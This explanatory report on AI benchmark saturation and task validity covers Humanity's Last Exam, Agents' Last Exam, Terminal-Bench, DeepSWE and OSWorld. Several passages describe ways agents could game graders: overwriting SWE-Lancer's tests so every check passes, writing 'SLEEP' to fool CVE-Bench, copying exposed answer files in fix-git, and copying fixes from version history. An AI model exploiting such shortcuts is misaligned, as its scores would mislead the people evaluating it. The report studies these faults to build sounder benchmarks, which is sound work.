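The gains may be somewhat too large, because Zhai and colleagues used answers from AI models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but a question was more likely to attract attention if the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key than if they shared the key's mistake. The corrections did not change the order of the models in the table, so the errors mostly distorted the level of the scores.

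The highest score that good answers could earn on the original exam is therefore uncertain. It would be about 74% if no good answer to any of the revised questions had been accepted. But models got some of those questions right before the corrections, so the highest possible score is probably higher. The 15.4% estimate from Phan and colleagues would put it near 85%.

Phan and colleagues also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to update with corrections and new questions. The updates could fix errors in the answer key, but they would also make old and new scores harder to compare. Artificial Analysis still uses the static version.

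### Scores with and without tools

By September 2026 the best models scored about 60% on the exam without tools. The table shows Anthropic's results for four of its models. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in April. The other figures come from the announcement of Fable 5.1, as quoted by Vellum, which sells tools for AI developers.

| Model | Release, 2026 | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
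| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 57.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 56.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 60.9% | 65.0% |

The best score without tools rose by 4.1 points from April to September, while the best score with tools rose by only 0.3. The standard error of a 65% score on 2,500 questions is about one point, so the four results with tools are practically the same.

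Tools probably help weaker models more, because a web search can supply a fact that a stronger model already knows. That would bring the scores closer together. The exam's errors may also be slowing further gains. If the ceiling is near 80%, a model that scores 65% already gets about four-fifths of the reachable points.

Scores with tools are also harder to compare between companies. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that a web search can turn up leaked answers. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had Claude Opus 4.6 read every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if a model had clearly taken it from such a site. Another developer with a shorter list of blocked sites could get a higher score from an equally good model.

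Independent tests without tools avoid that problem. Artificial Analysis ran the 2,158 text-only questions, and its top scores in August 2026 were 55.5% for Fable 5 and 54.9% for Opus 5. Both scores are about two points below Anthropic's figures.

### Tiers and renewal in Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, combines several of these methods. Its tasks come from professional work in 55 fields, and an agent completes them on a virtual machine with the field's usual software. For example, the agent may have to lay out a circuit board from a schematic or compute legal fees from a billing register.

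*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) describes a pool of 1,490 tasks. Outside experts submitted 960, and the team commissioned the other 530. The experts contributed past projects that had taken them days or weeks. Each submission had to involve a whole piece of work. Adding a color filter to a video was too small, but moving a running cheetah into footage of another race was acceptable. Engineers then tried the tasks, and a committee of experts checked the reference solutions and grading.

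When the paper appeared, 150 tasks were public, 1,017 were private and 323 were still awaiting a final check. The plan is to periodically move private tasks into the public set and retire old ones.

The team divided the tasks it tested into three tiers. Near-Term tasks are ones that current agents can partly complete, the Full-Spectrum tier has at least one task from each of the 55 fields, and the Last-Exam tier contains the hardest work. These are the pass rates from mid-2026:

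| Agent | Near-Term (67 tasks) | Full-Spectrum (55) | Last-Exam (38) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Cursor with Opus 4.7 | 29.9% | 20.0% | 2.6% | 20.4% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 13.4% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The hardest tier left plenty of room for progress, but it could not rank these agents, because three of them failed every task and a score of 2.6% means passing only one of the 38. An agent that fails all 38 could still have a true pass rate as high as about 9%. Nearly all of the measured difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came from the easier tiers.

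Sun and colleagues describe the top tier as tasks on which most agents score 0%, so it may also include broken tasks. There is better evidence that these tasks can be done than there is for Humanity's Last Exam, because an expert had already completed each project. But a grader can still reject good work. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 across the public tasks and traced about three-quarters to a poor understanding of the task or a poor approach. This suggests that the tasks are difficult, though some could still be faulty.

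Scores have risen since. *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, from Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark, covers the later version with 122 public tasks. It lists Gemini 4 Carbon first at 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4%, GPT-6 Astra at 42.6% and GPT-6.1 Terra at 41.8%. It gives only overall rates, so it doesn't show how much progress agents have made on the hardest tier.

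First and fifth place are five tasks apart, or 4.1 points. The unpaired standard error of that difference is larger, at about 6.4 points. The leading agents are therefore hard to tell apart, so the benchmark has already stagnated even though they fail more than half of the tasks.

Renewing the task set also changed the scores. On the earlier set of 147 public tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* reports scores of 38.2% for Opus 5.5 and 34.2% for GPT-6 Astra. With the same scaffolds, these models score 5.2 and 8.4 points higher on v1.1, and Opus 5.5's lead shrinks from 4.0 points to 0.8. The new set may be easier, or it may have fewer faulty tasks. Either way, comparing the 24.0% from mid-2026 with the 45.9% from November would overstate the agents' progress.

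A new public set appears about every six months, and private tasks determine the official ranking. This should limit leaks, but rotation alone does not raise the difficulty. If agents learn to complete most of the private pool, they will find tasks drawn from it easy even if nobody has seen those tasks before. To prevent this, the project would have to keep adding harder tasks, and it plans to expand the pool to 5,000.

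### A cure or a postponement

Hard versions have kept their power for very different lengths of time:

| Benchmark | Early top score | Later top score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 13.4% | 60.9% | about 19 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 months |
| Agents' Last Exam | 24.0% | 45.9%, on a changed set | about 5 months |

A low first score was a poor guide to how long a benchmark would last. SWE-bench Pro started higher than Humanity's Last Exam and climbed about three times as fast. Models may have improved faster at programming than at the academic skills the exam tests, and some agents copied fixes from SWE-bench Pro's version history. Errors in the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam may also have made it seem more durable, because they keep scores down however good the models become.

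The case for solving saturation with harder tasks depends on what the tasks are. Sun and colleagues argue that if a benchmark consists of real professional work, saturation would mean that agents are ready to do that work. There would then be less need for a successor. This argument is stronger for paid projects than for exam questions, because few people are paid to answer exam questions.

Sun and colleagues require tasks to have a result that a grader can check, so they accept tasks like reproducing an existing game and reject tasks like designing a role-playing game with monsters. This is a limitation because an agent could pass every reproduction task and still be a poor game designer. Lee makes a related point about benchmarks in general. People at work often have to find out what needs doing, deal with others and change their goals along the way, and they may not agree afterwards on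 whether the job went well.

Lee also expects harder tasks to help for only a limited time. He estimates that tasks that take people 40, 80 and 160 hours would keep METR's benchmark useful for at least a couple more years. But METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to measure how long tasks take, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers could take several weeks away from their jobs to do it. Running the agents is expensive too. One pass through the three tiers of Agents' Last Exam cost about $570 with GPT-5.5 in Codex and about $2,400 with Fable 5 in Claude Code.

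Builders can get more information from existing tasks by scoring them more finely, the alternative that *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) discusses. They can also include tasks with a wide range of difficulty from the start, so that some are informative for each new generation of models.

On the evidence so far, harder tasks delay saturation. They could prevent it only if benchmark builders kept producing valid tasks as fast as models improved, which is difficult. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam found about 13,000 questions that the best models of 2024 failed to answer correctly. More than a year after publication, even with experts and AI models checking the answers, Zhai and colleagues could not establish whether 689 of the final 2,500 questions were valid.

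## How a sound task is built and checked

*Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026), a report on training a small model for office work, points out that impossible tasks and very hard ones both produce low scores. A builder who wants difficult tasks therefore needs separate evidence that each task can be done and that its grader recognizes good work. Most of that evidence comes from fairly simple checks before release.

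Zhu and colleagues collected such checks in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has 43 items, drawn from 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience building benchmarks. Ten items concern task validity and cover the agent's tools, the environment and the setup of each task. Twenty concern outcome validity, and which of these apply depends on the type of grader. For example, a grader that searches a reply for the right phrase should not accept the phrase with "not" in front of it, or a reply that lists every possible answer. The other 13 items concern reporting. Builders should publish their tasks and grading code, guard against contamination, state which ability they mean to measure, estimate the effect of faults they could not remove, and give error margins and baseline scores.

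### One task from source to release

Terminal-Bench tests agents on work that people do by typing commands into a computer. In its task `fix-git`, someone has changed a website and then lost the changes. The agent must find them in a saved version that no longer belongs to any branch of the project's Git history, then merge them into the main branch. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes a fault in this task that got through a careful review, so the task shows what each step of construction can catch and what it can miss.

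The builder first chooses a source for the tasks. A newly invented problem has no solution online, but an expert trying to defeat current models may write a puzzle that nobody meets at work. For *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) started with 80,870 public recordings of people using a terminal. They kept 9,492 after dropping those that exposed private data, depended on unavailable websites or had no clear purpose. Scores on the finished benchmark correlated at only 0.20 with scores on Terminal-Bench. This suggests that the source affects what a benchmark measures, although the correlation is imprecise because so few systems were compared.

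The written instruction should describe the required result and leave the method to the agent. It must also mention everything the grader checks. Comparing the instruction with the grader catches hidden requirements of the kind that caused many wrong rejections in SWE-bench. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same fault in Terminal-Bench, where the grader for a database task, `query-optimize`, required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instruction didn't mention this. Wording can also trigger content filters. Gabor found a task that spoke of "stealing" the weights of a neural network, and a filter stopped the model before it could properly start.

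Next, the builder freezes the environment, usually in a container with fixed versions of every program. This protects the task from drift, meaning changes in outside software or websites after release. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, report that a solution to the original Terminal-Bench's `download-youtube` task could work one day and fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defenses against bots.

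The builder must also clear the environment of anything that gives away the answer. In `fix-git`, finished copies of the changed files were in a folder the agent could read. KernelBench, which has agents write fast programs for graphics chips, left the correct results in the chip's memory. A program could pass by reading them instead of calculating anything.

To check that the task is possible, the builder runs a reference solution in the frozen environment and confirms that the grader accepts it. This also catches missing software and graders that reject correct work, but a pass shows only that the solution and the grader agree. In the task `regex-log`, the reference solution accepts some malformed IP addresses that the instruction rules out, but the tests include no such address, so the solution still passes.

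The grader for `fix-git` compares the website's files with the expected versions but does not check whether a merge took place, so an agent could pass by copying the files from the exposed folder. A sounder grader would also inspect the project's history and confirm that unrelated files had not changed.

Builders of programming tasks can measure test coverage, which is how much of the code the tests run. They can also use mutation testing, which means planting bugs and checking whether the tests detect them. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used both to strengthen SWE-bench's tests. Improving coverage increased the number of strengthened tasks by 8, and mutation testing added another 53, so tests can run a line of code without checking that it does the right thing. Among 100 patches that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones, 46% had fundamentally wrong logic and 29% fixed only part of the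 problem.

If a model or a person does the grading, the builder also has to measure how consistent the verdicts are. Raw agreement can mislead. Two graders who each pass 90% of all work at random would still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the graders agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic such as kappa. Caban chose the papers by hand to cover different problems, so the share across the whole field may differ.

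Trial runs then test all the parts together. Chu and colleagues required three kinds:

- The full reference solution had to pass every test.
- An empty run, in which the agent did nothing, had to fail every test. This catches tasks that need no work.
- Runs with part of the solution removed had to fail at least one test. This catches lenient grading.

Of 5,035 tasks with a working environment, 1,530 met all three conditions. These runs would not reveal the shortcut in `fix-git`, because an agent has to look for it. Terminal-Bench's builders told an agent to try to cheat on every task, but the shortcut remained. Zhu and colleagues advise builders to investigate odd results from ordinary agents, since failure on an easy task may mean that it is impossible, and success on only the difficult tasks may point to a shortcut.

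A person who has not seen the solution can then attempt the task from the instruction alone. This catches facts the author knew but forgot to write down and shows how long the work takes, but it is expensive. The published process for Terminal-Bench 3.0 includes runs by leading agents and reviews by experts, but no blind attempt by a person.

Independent review catches tasks that are unrealistic or make sense only to their author. In version 3.0, each task goes through a written proposal, automated checks, model judges, agent runs, a reviewer and a senior reviewer.

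Some faults will appear only after release, so the builder needs a way to correct tasks without mixing old and new results. Since version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team has used a three-part version number to tell users what to do with existing scores. If the team removed the exposed folder from `fix-git`, the first number would rise and users would have to rerun their agents. If it only changed the grader to check for a merge, the second number would rise and users could regrade saved work. A change to the documentation raises the third number and leaves scores valid. Regrading is possible because the team saves the files each agent produces and grades them in a separate container.

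A benchmark maintainer who replied to Gabor objected to frequent updates because the tasks need to stay fixed for people to compare results over time. Developers often withdraw old models before anyone can rerun them on the updated tasks. Version numbers prevent false comparisons between old and new results, but the withdrawn models still have no scores on the new version.

### How ten benchmarks fared

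Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting. Eight were published with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design.

In tau-bench, agents serve simulated airline and shop customers. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right response leaves the booking database unchanged, and the benchmark counted an unchanged database as success. An agent that returned nothing therefore scored 38%, while an agent running GPT-4o scored 35%. An agent could pass a few other tasks by printing the entire database, because their grader only searched the reply for particular text.

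SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach. An agent could list and overwrite the files without the password, so it could replace every test with a statement that 1 equals 1 and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

KernelBench had a grading fault besides the answers left in memory. It tested each program on random numbers but never varied the size or memory layout of the data, so programs that would fail on other layouts could pass. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. In WebArena, loose text matching and an unchecked model judge overstated agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

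The figures for tau-bench and SWE-Lancer are the scores an agent could get without the skill being tested. They overstate the inflation in real results, because an agent that reads the airline's rules and refuses a forbidden change passes legitimately. The summary counts are also crude because each checklist item is worth one point. A benchmark could satisfy nearly all of them and still have one fault that makes its scores meaningless, as SWE-Lancer does.

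Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, the security benchmark. Some of its attacks tell a database to pause if a guess is correct, then time the reply. The grader looked for the command `SLEEP` in the database log, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in its query, even if the database never paused. This inflated scores by 32.5 points. Another grader checked whether the attacked website had contacted a forbidden server, but agents could contact that server themselves. Fixing this lowered success rates by 10 points. Zhu and colleagues report that the repairs reduced overestimation by 33 points in total, so most of the reduction seems to come from the `SLEEP` repair.

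NIST's later tests of CVE-Bench still found agents producing the effect of an attack without using the intended flaw. The software company ServiceNow released an audited version of WebArena called WebArena Verified. It is less clear whether the maintainers of tau-bench, SWE-Lancer and KernelBench fixed the faults described above. Gabor, writing months after the checklist appeared, still distrusts announcements of huge gains on KernelBench. A score on any of these three benchmarks means little unless the evaluators state the version and how they handled the known exploits.

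### Terminal-Bench after careful review

Terminal-Bench 2.0 appeared in November 2025 with 89 tasks. People spent an average of three hours reviewing each one, with help from language models. Within months, more than 50 user reports of faulty tasks were open on the project's public trackers.

Terminal-Bench 2.1, released in May 2026, corrected 28 tasks, or 31% of the benchmark. The AI developer Z.ai had already found 11 of them, other public reports identified five, and a new audit by Buchanan and colleagues identified 14, with some overlap. Some tasks had several faults. The instructions and grader did not match in 57% of the corrected tasks, outside software or websites had changed in 43%, and 29% had too little memory, time or other resources. The release note (Terminal-Bench, 2026) lists nine cases of outside changes, while Buchanan and colleagues list 12, so the classification depends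 somewhat on who does it.

Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both versions. The largest gain was about 12 points, for Claude Code with Opus 4.6, which also rose three places. The overall ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the corrected tasks. Agents passed each of these at most 15% of the time in 2.0 but more than half the time after the repairs, mostly because the new graders accepted solutions that the old ones had wrongly rejected. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower. Most of the corrected tasks were difficult enough that weak agents would fail them anyway, and some repairs made grading stricter.

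No task in 2.1 remains unsolved, but the benchmark soon ran out of room at the top. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex led with 87.4%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, which now marks the benchmark as archived. Version 3.0 has 74 harder tasks from seven fields, and the best agent at its release, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 34.4%. The Terminal-Bench team published scores for six other models on both versions:

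| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

The range from best to worst roughly doubles, from 9.2 points to 19.5, although most of the increase comes from Fable 5 pulling ahead.

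Even the longer review process evidently left many faults in version 3.0 for users to find. For 4.0, the team fixed 19 of the original 74 tasks, about a quarter and close to the share corrected in 2.1. It also removed eight tasks: two because models refused them, two because solutions had become public, two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems, and two because every model in the latest generation solved them in all five attempts.

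### DeepSWE and its maker

In May 2026, the startup Datacurve released DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks based on 91 open-source projects in TypeScript, JavaScript, Python, Rust and Go. The tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never submitted to the projects, so models have no official fix to remember or look up.

The prompts are short, but *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that solutions need about 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-bench Pro. One task asks the agent to extend ABS, a small programming language, so that a user can take every second or third item from a list. Tasks like this allow many valid designs, so Datacurve wrote each one its own grader, which checks how the finished program behaves. A grader can, for example, run some ABS code and check the output. The agent can therefore name its functions as it likes, unlike in the Pylint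 task from SWE-bench Verified.

At launch, DeepSWE scores ranged from 70% for GPT-5.5 to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* treats Haiku's drop as a sign that such models had scored too high on easier, possibly contaminated tests. That may be true, but much larger tasks would lower a weak model's score in any case.

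Datacurve has a commercial interest in these results. AI Engineer (2026), a conference organizer, notes that the company builds training data for coding agents. When Datacurve launched DeepSWE, it also criticized the grading of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from its competitor Scale AI. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro two months later supported that criticism, but this does not show that DeepSWE's own graders are better.

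The most useful outside check came within a week, when Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran every reference solution through its task's grader. This took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. At first all 113 solutions failed because Kim's machine lacked a piece of software. Once it was installed, 109 passed and four kept failing, even when Kim ran them one at a time. The cause could have been a broken task, an unreliable test or drift. On this evidence, at least 3.5% of the tasks could not be trusted as released. The check can't detect a grader that accepts bad work. To measure how often that happens, people would have to read patches that passed, as METR's maintainers did for SWE-bench Verified.

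Datacurve issued version 1.1 in June. According to the announcement, DeepSWE (2026), the new version fixed drift and removed unreliable tests, which may have resolved some of Kim's four cases. It also moved grading to a fresh container, so an agent can no longer pass by tampering with the testing software. Most scores changed by only a few points, though Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%. Claude Fable 5 led with 70%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 59%.

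Model developers have since reported higher scores. Google reported 77.9% for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects such scores. But developers do not all use the same scaffold, and Epoch AI publishes Datacurve's own results, so neither the developers' scores nor Epoch AI's are an independent test of the benchmark.

### The price of careful work

Reviewing 89 tasks for three hours each takes about 267 hours, not counting the time to write them. For version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team set out to collect 100 tasks on which the best model would score at most 30%. More than 100 contributors and reviewers produced 74 tasks, and the best model scored slightly above 30%.

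Small task sets give imprecise scores. If an agent attempts each task once, the standard error is about 4.3 points for a score of 70% on DeepSWE's 113 tasks and 5.5 points for 34% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, compared with 1.8 points for 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Leaderboard margins can understate this uncertainty. DeepSWE lists Opus 4.8 at 59%, plus or minus 2 points, but that margin covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks.

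A larger set of tasks isn't necessarily better if more of them are faulty. Suppose that 16% of 500 tasks reject all good work. An agent that can do 80% of such jobs would score about 67%, and adding tasks with the same fault rate would not correct the 13-point error. Faults that affect all agents alike do less harm to a ranking, so a large, rougher set may be good enough to rank agents. A few carefully checked tasks are better for estimating how much an agent can do.

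Automating task construction can reduce the need for scarce expert time. Chu and colleagues used language models to write the instructions, environments and tests for all 1,530 tasks in TerminalWorld, but they still reviewed 200 by hand and tested the leading agents on those.

Models can also help find faults. When Buchanan and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex classify the faults in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the two agreed with a kappa of 0.80. The audit system flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 on the final list of corrected tasks, which gives a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. The system had helped to compile that list, so it would probably do worse against an independent one. In Gabor's smaller audit, Claude Opus 4.5 gave low ratings to 15 tasks. Gabor confirmed problems in ten, rejected two and lacked the expertise to judge three.

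A test on another benchmark shows more of what such systems miss. Buchanan and colleagues ran their system on 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from many benchmarks, and the Harbor-Index maintainers reviewed all 34 by hand. The maintainers confirmed 12 of the system's 14 flags. The system missed a wrong reference answer, a grader that gave inconsistent results, and a question with two plausible answers. It also missed two bugs in shared grading code that affected 13 tasks.

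Cheaper models agreed poorly about drift, with a kappa between 0.21 and 0.41. Rerunning the reference solution detects drift more reliably and, as Kim's audit shows, can cost almost nothing. Repairs need more judgment, because some of the fixes proposed for Terminal-Bench only loosened a test until the reported failure went away, and the instruction and the grader still conflicted. Buchanan and colleagues therefore let their agents propose changes, but a human maintainer decides whether to accept them.

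## What computer-use benchmarks measure

Much office work happens in programs built for people with a mouse and keyboard, so some benchmarks give an agent a whole desktop computer to operate. The best known is OSWorld, where the top score rose from 12.2% in 2024 to 90.2% in August 2026. Its successor, OSWorld 2.0, has much longer tasks, and when it was released in June 2026, the best agent completed only about a fifth of them. On both benchmarks, a grader judges the work by the files, settings and records that remain at the end, which is difficult because people can do the same office task in many acceptable ways.

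### How an agent operates a desktop

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWORLD*, describe the original benchmark. A run goes roughly as follows:

1. The evaluation software starts a virtual machine, loads the task's files and opens the right programs. Many tasks begin in the middle of a job, for example with a spreadsheet already open.
2. The agent receives a written instruction and a screenshot. It may also get the accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons, menus and fields on the screen.
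3. The model writes an action, such as `click(300, 540)` to click at a position on the screen or `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')` to copy something.
4. The scaffold carries out the action and returns a new screenshot.
5. The cycle repeats until the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL because it considers the task impossible, or reaches the step limit.

Newer agents can also send several actions in one tool call, as some did in the tests in *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). This saves time, but the agent doesn't see the screen between those actions.

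After the run, the grader saves any open documents, fetches the data it needs and applies a check written for the task. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the grader checks whether any remain in the browser. For a spreadsheet task, it compares the finished file with a reference copy. For an email task, it reads the recipient field from the accessibility tree to check that the agent addressed the message to the right people.

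In 30 of the 369 tasks, the user asks for something impossible, and the correct response is FAIL. An agent that always gave this response would score 8.1% without using the computer. The best agent in the 2024 experiments scored only about four percentage points more.

### From 12% to 90%

People completed 72.4% of the original OSWorld tasks, and agents passed that level within about two years. OpenAI reported about 38% for its Computer-Using Agent in January 2025, and CoACT-1 reached 60.8% that July. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the top system, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, at 90.2%.

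Part of this rise may come from repairs to the benchmark. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent roughly two months fixing some 300 reported problems. Websites had changed or begun to block agents. One task required exporting a file from a speed-testing site that no longer offered exports.

Other problems came from solutions the team hadn't foreseen. An agent asked to double-space two paragraphs could reasonably change the empty line between them or leave it alone, but the grader didn't accept both. The team had also marked a request to change a code editor's background as impossible, although an extension could do it.

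Epoch AI later reviewed the repaired benchmark and found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. In one, the agent must find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the grader also requires a pickup time of noon, which the instruction doesn't mention. In another, the agent must zoom out of a spreadsheet "a little bit", and the grader accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. The OSWorld team had changed a further 10% of the instructions since releasing OSWorld-Verified, so two scores under that name may come from slightly different tasks.

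OSWorld-Verified now barely separates the best models. In figures R&D World collected in June 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 85.4%, Fable 5 scored 85.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%. The highest and lowest of these scores differ by 2 points, or about seven tasks, which is less than the unpaired standard error of the difference, about 2.7 points. About a tenth of the tasks have faults, so these scores are probably close to the highest achievable, and the benchmark is saturated or nearly so.

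### What the short tasks leave out

Xie and colleagues found that people took a median of about two minutes per task. According to Epoch AI, most tasks can be done in fewer than ten actions, and only 5% need more than 50. In a typical task, the agent has to fill the background of an image with green when the image is already open in an editor.

Many tasks also require little use of the screen. An agent can do about 15% of the tasks using only terminal commands, and in another 30% it can replace much of the clicking with a Python script. A script can fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet, for example, and the grader will accept the result, as a user probably would. A higher score may therefore reflect better programming rather than better use of a graphical interface.

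Some of the difficulty comes from vague instructions. One task asks the agent to align a text box to the right, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed over whether this clearly meant the text or the box. Guessing what a user wants is useful, but it is a different skill from operating the software.

Tasks in computer-use benchmarks rarely require an agent to keep track of facts from several programs, respond to a change of plan, or decide when to ask a question, but OSWorld 2.0 tests all three.

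### Longer workflows in OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, with an estimated median human time of about 1.6 hours. Two annotators each gave a time range for every task, such as 10 to 30 minutes, and Yuan and colleagues combined the midpoints.

The team built or installed 31 websites that stand in for services such as Gmail, Slack and an online bank. The sites don't change between runs or block agents, and the grader can read their stored records afterward. In ten tasks, new information, such as an email or chat message that changes the requirements, arrives while the agent is working. Six tasks test whether the agent notices a problem and asks the user about it. A language model plays the user and answers only from a fixed set of facts about the task.

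Yuan and colleagues present the tasks as authentic professional work, and many of the documents are real or adapted from real ones. But about 90% of the tasks came from trained annotators, who learned the software from tutorials and manuals and took ideas from online discussions and their own work. Only a small share came from interviews with practitioners. Agents' Last Exam, by contrast, uses projects that its expert contributors had completed themselves.

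### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, the user has attended the NeurIPS conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants to claim the costs through a system called ExpenseFlow. The receipts are in an email inbox, the charges are in a bank account, and the employer's rules are in an open document. Yuan and colleagues describe a run in which the agent did the following:

- **Steps 1 to 9:** It read the rules and found the account codes, such as 10120 for conference airfare.
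- **Steps 10 to 102:** It went through the inbox and opened the receipts. One, for four nights in Menlo Park, lists $1,846.00 for the nights, $260.61 for service and $247.38 for tax. The agent had to pick out the total, $2,353.99.
- **Step 139:** It opened an old expense report to find the user's employee number and cost center, which the instruction and emails don't give.
- **Step 249:** It filtered the bank transactions to compare the travel charges with the receipts.
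- **Step 274:** It ran a Python script that put the evidence into three documents.
- **Steps 290 to 492:** It filled in the form with five expense lines, attached the documents, chose an approver and submitted the claim.

The task can also change while the agent is working. A new email may require the agent to revise the claim, and the agent should ask the user before submitting if the evidence is inconsistent or incomplete.

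A task has an average of about 27 checkpoints, each with its own weight, and counts as completed only if the agent satisfies all of them. In one task, the agent submitted a claim that had the wrong location for a daily allowance and was missing some images from its attachments. The claim earned a partial score of 0.76, but the task did not count as completed.

Programs award most of the points. A language model judges the checkpoints that need interpretation, such as whether an edited image meets the request, and these account for 11.5% of the total score. In a test on 20 tasks, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with human labels on 98.5% of such checkpoints.

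Before release, the team checked for graders that gave credit for wrong results or took points off for harmless differences in format. A coding agent wrote tests for each grader, two people completed each task, and several leading agents attempted it. Some graders did give credit for wrong results. For example, if the user wants the shortest walking route, a grader that checks only the stops would also accept a driving route.

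Some faults got through. Claude Opus 4.7 lost points on a visa application because of a fault in how the grader standardized answers, even though it had noticed that a bank certificate showed $12,000 when the applicant needed $18,000, obtained a corrected one and submitted the form. GPT-5.5 passed a task based on Chrome's dinosaur game with a script that read the pixels and sent the key presses, so the result didn't show whether it could play from screenshots.

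It is unclear how common such faults are. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label the runs of four models, and people then verified the labels. In 31% to 43% of runs, depending on the model, a mismatch between the agent's work and what the environment or grader recorded may have contributed to the failure. The label also covers expired sessions and missing files, so these percentages are not error rates, but they suggest that some of the low scores have causes other than the agent.

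### Scores at release and since

The table shows results from June 2026, when each agent could take up to 500 steps.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | about $22 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | about $7 |

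GPT-5.5 did about as much of the work as Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks. With 108 tasks, though, even the 7.6-point gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is only 1.5 unpaired standard errors.

Agents completed a smaller share of the longer tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks estimated to take a person less than 45 minutes, and Opus 4.7 completed 20%. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M3 all failed to complete any of the 17 longest tasks, which were estimated to take more than 163 minutes. But human time is an imperfect guide to difficulty. The agents earned an average partial score below 0.3 on 44% of the tasks that a person could finish in under half an hour.

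The best completion rate more than doubled in less than six months. The table below combines the early December leaderboard from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* with developers' own results collected by Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks.

| System | Tasks completed | Partial score | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev |
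| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Steel.dev |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | Steel.dev |

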